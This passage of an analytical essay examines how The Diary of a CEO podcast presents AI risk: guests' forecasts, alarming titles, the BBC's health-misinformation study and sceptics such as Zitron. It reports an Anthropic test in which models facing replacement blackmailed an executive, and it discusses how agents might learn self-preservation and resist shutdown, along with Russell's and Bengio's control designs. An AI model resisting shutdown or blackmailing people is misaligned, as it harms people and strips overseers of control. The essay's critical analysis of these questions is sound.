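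Harris's favourite precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Bartlett answers with climate change, where decades of warnings have not been enough. Harris concedes that AI will be even harder, because it brings military and scientific power as well as economic growth. Companies also had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals. Harris's equivalent is narrow AI, built for particular purposes such as farming or teaching, and he thinks governments could monitor advanced chips much as they monitor uranium. He also cites the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan, but it is a less encouraging precedent than he suggests, because India had suspended it seven months before the interview.

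It is unclear whether Bartlett or Harris first called for protests. One transcript attributes "I think we need to protest" to Bartlett, but it sometimes confuses the speakers, and the Cockatoo transcript does not name them. Harris agrees that "it's going to come to that". He wants a mass movement, with people voting only for politicians who treat AI as a top issue, and suggests that listeners start by sending the video to the ten most powerful people they know. Bartlett then offers everyone a personal link that counts the viewers they bring in, with caps and diaries as rewards for those who spread the episode fastest. The movement needed publicity, but this first practical step was also a marketing campaign for the podcast. In the same conversation, Bartlett says he invests in the benefits of AI and that anyone who looked up his investments would find him "such a contradiction".

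### Machines with aims of their own

The Diary Of A CEO released its interview with Russell, *2030 Might Be The Point Of No Return!* (2025), on 4 December. One of the interview's main ideas is the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of humans and gorillas split millions of years ago, humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. People could end up in the same position with superintelligent AI. The comparison is more useful for understanding what people could lose than for estimating how likely that loss is, because people design AI, whereas gorillas had no part in designing humans.

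Russell has spent a decade working on a different design. In his book *Human Compatible*, he proposes machines that aim only to give people what they want and are never certain what that is. A machine with a fixed goal, by contrast, has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

Suppose such a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 10 points. If it acts at once, the average result is 6 − 4 = 2 points. If it first lets the owner block the plan, and the owner does so whenever the plan is harmful, the average rises to 6 points. The machine therefore does better by leaving the owner in charge. This advantage disappears if the machine has no uncertainty about what the owner wants, and it shrinks if the owner makes many mistakes. Nobody has yet shown how to build a leading AI model on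 this principle.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is most concerned about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. His interview of 18 December 2025, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!*, covers how agents might develop goals that people can't control. Models could plausibly learn self-preservation from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive. They could also learn it when developers reward them for completing tasks, which they can't do if someone shuts them down.

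Harris had described a test of this kind. Anthropic gave AI models a fictional company's emails, which revealed that the company was about to replace them and that an executive was having an affair. By his account, the leading models resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96% of runs. This shows what the models of 2025 could do in a situation designed to encourage blackmail. In its description of his episode, The Diary Of A CEO turned the result into a warning that AI "will blackmail humans", in a sentence that ends with the date 2027.

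Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop a safer alternative that he calls Scientist AI. It would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. It could also guard other systems by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. For this to work, the guard would have to understand the plans of an agent that might be as clever as it is. Companies would still want agents to do work, and somebody could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal. The design might prevent unwanted goals, but it would not prevent misuse or end the race.

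Rules would therefore still matter, and Russell wants companies to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt, he says that AGI should wait until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and has broad public support, and that an open letter about advanced AI was not meant to demand a ban. He admits that "safe" is much easier to define for an aircraft than for AI.

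### Deadlines, odds and remedies

The producers used the same line, "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!", in the titles of the Harris and Bengio episodes, which came out three weeks apart. Harris sets no such deadline in his interview. He comes closest when he says that most people in the industry expect AGI in two to ten years, so the title uses the low end of other people's range. A machine-written summary of the Bengio episode also gives a figure of about two years, but the software may have taken it from the title.

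None of the deadlines has passed as of December 2026. Harris's two years end on 27 November 2027. Bengio's end on 18 December 2027, as do the 24 months in his title's claim that "These Jobs Won't Exist". The "global collapse" in Yampolskiy's description is also dated 2027, while his claim about five jobs and Russell's "Point Of No Return" are dated 2030. It is hard to see what would count as everything changing. The claims about jobs should be the easiest to check, although the titles do not name the jobs.

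Yampolskiy expects AGI around 2027, whereas Hinton thinks superintelligence is probably 10 to 20 years away. A machine-written summary of Russell's interview puts the danger of extinction within five to ten years. Yampolskiy considers disaster almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, while Hinton guesses the chance is 10 to 20%. Harris, Russell and Bengio rely less on their own estimates and argue that even a small chance of extinction is too high for a few companies to accept on everyone's behalf.

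Their remedies depend less on these odds than on whether they think the technical problem can be solved. Yampolskiy thinks it can't, so he would keep narrow AI and give up on general superintelligence. Russell and Bengio each have a design for safer AI and want rules that give such designs a chance. Hinton has no design and doubts that anyone will slow down, so he wants governments to make companies put far more of their resources into safety. Harris wants an international agreement backed by public pressure. The plans of Harris and Yampolskiy will fail if Hinton is right that competition can't be slowed, and those of Hinton, Russell and Bengio will fail if Yampolskiy is right that control is impossible.

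## Criticism, sceptical guests and the evidence of influence

Critics have objected to the titles and thumbnails of *The Diary of a CEO*, to how gently Bartlett questions his guests, and to his choice of guests. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a good interview can have a misleading title and an unchallenged guest may still be right.

### Titles that drift towards fear

Matt Lakajev, founder of Seven Figure Creators, a business for online content creators, blames the show's split testing. He told the Australian trade publication Mediaweek that if a team keeps testing thumbnails and headlines for ever, "it'll either be World War III or porn", because those grab attention. *From credibility to clickbait* (Lee, 2026) reports his view that, before forming a conscious thought, people look for danger, then for something they recognise, then for novelty. A thumbnail with a famous scientist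 and a line about extinction offers both danger and a familiar face.

Lakajev knows the trade, but he also makes his living in it and may benefit from a striking theory about it. He gives no test results, and Lee quotes nobody else. Lakajev's example is an interview about war rather than AI, with the geopolitical analyst Jiang Xueqin. He says people click because they think Jiang is announcing World War III, then find that "he's not actually saying that".

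Hinton's "Already Lost Control" title had the same problem. That supports Lakajev's description of the titles, but it doesn't show that testing made them this way. To show that, we would need to know which titles competed and how each one did. Lee's complaint that the show measures only clicks is also too simple, because YouTube's tool picks the version with the most watch time. But fear may also keep people watching, and Lakajev himself mentions retention.

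He remembers "really wholesome conversations" from a few years ago, but the alarming style is older than his account suggests. Gawdat's "EMERGENCY EPISODE" came out in 2023. In a 2024 piece for UnHerd, Josiah Gogarty listed thumbnails that read "do not buy a house!" and "stop using scented candles!" He argued that such podcasts value information only for its "capacity to surprise".

The style continued in July 2026, when Bartlett interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the future of AI. The title of the episode, *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), includes the line "AI Has A 70% Chance Of Going Horribly Wrong!", while the description gives a 70% chance that AI "leads to human extinction". Many outcomes would be horrible without killing everyone, so the producers have attached the same number to two different forecasts.

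Bartlett told Gawdat in 2023 that people don't act until they feel there is a crisis. That is a reasonable defence of an alarming title that is true, but a much weaker defence of "We've Already Lost Control", which gives viewers little reason to act. People who share Hinton's fears also have reason to dislike the title, because he wants companies to spend far more on safety while there is still time.

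### The BBC's study of the health episodes

The best evidence that Bartlett lets guests make false claims is about medicine. In December 2024 the BBC World Service published an investigation, *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast*. Its journalists looked at the 23 health-related episodes released between April and November that year and found potentially harmful claims in 15. They checked those 15 with four medical experts, including a professor of cancer research and a diabetes adviser to the NHS. They counted advice as harmful if following it could damage someone's health. The 15 episodes contained an average of 14 harmful claims each.

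That average leaves out the other eight episodes. If they contained no harmful claims, the average for all 23 would be about nine, which is still high.

In one episode, the cancer researcher Thomas Seyfried, who promotes a ketogenic diet as a treatment, suggested that radiotherapy and chemotherapy extend patients' lives by only a month or two. Bartlett did not react, although cancer survival in Britain has doubled in 50 years. In another, the doctor Aseem Malhotra called the Covid vaccine "a net negative for society". Bartlett defended airing this by saying the truth is "usually somewhere in the middle", and compared unpopular ideas to those of the suffragettes, Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

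Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that the show offers guests freedom of expression and researches them thoroughly. It said it wanted a range of voices, "not just those Steven and the DOAC team necessarily agree with". It also objected that the BBC had reviewed a "limited proportion" of nearly 400 guests. According to The London Economic, the company said the BBC had done so to create a "broader, partial narrative".

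The BBC looked at every health episode over eight months, and its figures describe only those episodes. The objection about numbers would be a good one if the BBC had judged the whole show instead. The appeal to free expression is weaker still. The NESS's *Podcast Pseudoscience* (2024), a blog post by a sceptics' group, calls it a way of avoiding journalistic responsibility. A host can air an opinion he doesn't share and still ask what the evidence is. No regulator makes Bartlett do so, because Ofcom, which sets accuracy rules for British broadcasters, does not cover podcasts.

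The BBC also pointed out that Bartlett had invested in Huel, which makes meal replacements, and Zoe, which sells a nutrition programme. The founders of both companies had been guests on the show. Britain's advertising regulator had banned two Facebook adverts in which he promoted the companies' products without disclosing his stake. His AI investments raise a similar question about conflicts of interest, but they are harder to connect with his choice of guests, since warnings about extinction are an unusual way to promote AI companies.

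None of this shows that the AI episodes are equally inaccurate. The BBC's experts could compare a claim about chemotherapy with decades of patient records, but forecasts about 2030 can't be checked yet, and computer scientists disagree about superintelligence far more than oncologists do about chemotherapy. Seyfried and Malhotra were also arguing against the main view in medicine, while Hinton, Bengio and Russell are leading scientists in their own field. Their standing is a good reason to interview them, though it doesn't make their forecasts correct.

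Hinton would also have given his warning without Bartlett. According to Fortune (2024), he told NPR before he came on the show that machines "could decide to take over" and that people need to work out now how to prevent it. In October 2025 he appeared on another podcast. Its notes, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), describe a campaign to convince governments, companies and citizens that began when he left Google. This is a good defence of the interview, but it doesn't justify the episode's title.

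There is no well-known equivalent of the BBC's study for the AI episodes. Reviewers could produce one by setting aside the forecasts and checking what guests say about the present, such as Gawdat's claim that ChatGPT had an IQ of 155 or Harris's description of the Stanford payroll data.

Researchers who reject the warnings have mostly criticised bigger targets than Bartlett. In *Episode 24* of Dreaming Against The Machine (2026), for example, the computer scientist Cal Newport discussed claims of AI doom in the news and their origins. The episode's title calls AI doom a "myth", but its description does not mention *The Diary of a CEO*.

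### Two guests who think the fear is marketing

Hinton, Yampolskiy, Harris, Russell and Bengio all thought that AI might escape human control. In 2026 Bartlett also invited people who think the industry exaggerates what AI can do.

Scott Galloway, a professor of marketing at New York University, came on the show in May. According to the description of the episode, *AI Wasn’t Built For You. The Rich Don’t Need You Anymore!* (2026), he explained why "the AI job apocalypse is just marketing hype". On this view, AI companies profit from fear of mass job losses because investors will pay more for a technology that can replace everyone.

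According to the episode description, Galloway thinks AI and robots will reshape work but may not destroy it completely. The title suggests a bleaker view, since someone who reads that the rich don't need them any more will probably expect an episode about losing their job to a machine. Galloway also worries about inequality, which may be where the line about the rich comes from.

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter about the technology industry, went further in August. The full title of The Diary of a CEO's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026) continues "AI Is The World's Greatest SCAM, And They All Know It!", and the description adds that a crash "could wipe out the ENTIRE economy!" The video has also had a second title, which appears on Summify's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* and ends with "They're LYING About AI, 2027 Is When It All Breaks!"

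The producers package episodes in alarming terms, but they do not consistently favour one view of AI. They presented 2027 as the year of "global collapse" caused by AI when promoting Yampolskiy's interview, and as the year the AI business falls apart when promoting Zitron's. In one description they said that AI would take 99% of jobs, and a year later they promised in another to explain "Why AI won't take your job".

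Bartlett seems to have questioned Zitron quite hard. The chapter headings include "Could Your Narrative Be Helping AI Companies?" and "What Would It Take For You To Change Your Mind About AI?", and one section covers rebuttals by technology executives. The two also discuss people who wrongly dismissed the internet and the iPhone. The chapters of Galloway's episode include a question about what would prove the sceptics wrong.

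Hinton's chapters have nothing like this. The list on his episode's YouTube page (The Diary Of A CEO, 2025) includes a question about whether regulation holds the West back against China, but most headings are prompts for him to describe dangers. Producers write these headings, so they are only a rough guide to an interview, and Bartlett did press Gawdat and Harris on several points. Still, Bartlett could have asked Hinton what would change his mind.

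The criticism that Bartlett only invites people who are frightened of AI fits 2025 better than 2026. But neither Galloway nor Zitron is an AI researcher, and viewers won't get a technical reply to Hinton from them.

A remark by the security researcher Michał Zalewski suggests a different bias, toward guests who sound certain. He says that the surest way to gain a following is to take strong positions that leave no room for doubt, and that people who say "the market could go either way" get few podcast invitations. Yampolskiy and Zitron both take such positions, though they agree on almost nothing. Hinton, by contrast, says he is agnostic about whether things will end well, but his episode still got a confident title.

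### Where the evidence contradicts Zitron

Zitron's argument, detailed in Shortform's *The Man Who Calls BS On AI* (2026), is mainly financial. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend heavily on computing from the same companies. He says the AI revenue of all the major players is barely more than $100 billion, and that the two start-ups account for 70% of it. Meanwhile, companies have committed over $1 trillion to data centres and chips. By his account, OpenAI lost $20.9 billion last year and will run out of money by 2027.

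Zitron expects that without OpenAI's demand, companies would buy fewer chips and Nvidia's revenue would fall sharply. Nvidia makes up 7 to 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and many Americans keep their retirement savings in funds that track it. He predicts that key technology shares would lose 50 to 70% of their value, and that households would then spend less and employers would lay people off.

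Some of his comparisons make OpenAI's position look worse than it is. A trillion dollars of equipment should earn money for several years, so its cost shouldn't be compared with a single year's revenue. He also says that a $200 subscription can use up to $14,000 of computing a month, but this is the cost of an extreme user, and the company's losses depend on the average one. His basic worry still holds, because OpenAI needs enormous amounts of new money and investors could stop providing it.

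Zitron's claims about what AI can do are much weaker. According to Shortform, he describes language models as pattern matchers that cannot reason and are good only at producing content, summarising and helping with code. By late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs. It could not have found those solutions by summarising existing text, because nobody had written them yet.

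Zitron's record on this subject is poor. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed his past statements in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* and found that he had repeatedly denied progress while it was happening. In December 2024 Zitron said generative AI products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year". In January 2026 he said the models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu adds that Zitron had admitted some limited improvement by mid-2026.

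Luu also checked Zitron's November 2024 claim that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. According to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, Zitron changed his argument when OpenAI's revenue grew too. In 2024 he had said that the tools produced little value for their cost. Later he suggested that OpenAI was counting free usage as sales, but conceded that he had no proof.

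A crash is still possible, because AI could be extremely capable and lose money for the people who funded it. In the dot-com bust, which Zitron and Bartlett discuss, most of the companies failed, but the internet went on to change the economy, partly over cables that investors had paid for. Zitron replies that AI chips would have little use after a crash. That depends on whether people still want AI at a lower price, and they seem likely to pay for a model that can do difficult work.

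He makes a fairer point about blackmail. He told Bartlett that dramatic stories about AI misbehaving came from tests in which people had deliberately prompted the models. That is true of the Anthropic test Harris had described, but an artificial test can still reveal a real tendency.

### Views, headlines and persuasion

Hinton's episode has the best-documented audience. By late August 2025 the video had 9.21 million views and 208,303 likes, according to an unofficial copy of its YouTube page. Podex put the count at 12 million in May 2026. If both counts are right, about three quarters of the 12 million views came in the first ten weeks. Dated counts for the other AI interviews are hard to find, and those interviews may not have done as well, because few guests are as famous as Hinton.

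Nine million YouTube views could mean an audience of fewer or more than nine million people. Someone who watches an interview in three sittings may add three views, but the count leaves out everyone who listened in a podcast app or saw a clip on another site.

Newspapers and magazines have spread the guests' claims beyond the podcast. *AI expert says it's 'not a question' that AI will take over* (Burleigh, 2025) appeared in Fortune five days after Yampolskiy's episode and focused on his forecast of 99% unemployment. Burleigh had reported on Gawdat's interview for the same magazine a month earlier. The new article also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought unemployment might reach 20%, so readers could at least see how extreme Yampolskiy's forecast was.

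But the article leaves out Yampolskiy's caveat about slow adoption. The headline also presents "80 hours a week of free time" as a consolation. In the passage Burleigh quotes, Yampolskiy asks what people would do with those hours and who would pay for them, which sounds more like a worry than a benefit.

A reader of that story might never have heard of the podcast. In 2023, the OECD's incident monitor had also repeated a simplified version of Gawdat's advice about having children. Such coverage shows that journalists and institutions treat the show as a source of news, but it is weaker evidence of what their readers came to believe.

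When Bartlett promoted Russell's interview, he wrote that millions had listened to Hinton and other experts on AI safety, and that this showed him how concerned and curious the public was. If he is right, many viewers were already worried before they watched. The episodes may have given them better arguments, or more to worry about, without changing their minds.

Opinion polls alone would not distinguish between these possibilities, because people who became more worried about AI in 2025 had also used chatbots, read about layoffs and perhaps heard Hinton on the radio. The personal links Bartlett offered after Harris's interview could show how many viewers each person brought in, but not what those viewers thought afterwards.

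An experiment could isolate the show's effect, which views and press coverage cannot do. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch Hinton's interview or an episode on another subject, then ask both groups about AI immediately and again some weeks later. A third group could see only the title, thumbnail and opening clips. If that group believed humans had already lost control, while those who watched the full interview did not, the packaging would be causing measurable harm. The result would apply to more people than YouTube's view count includes, because far more people see a title than watch a 90-minute video.
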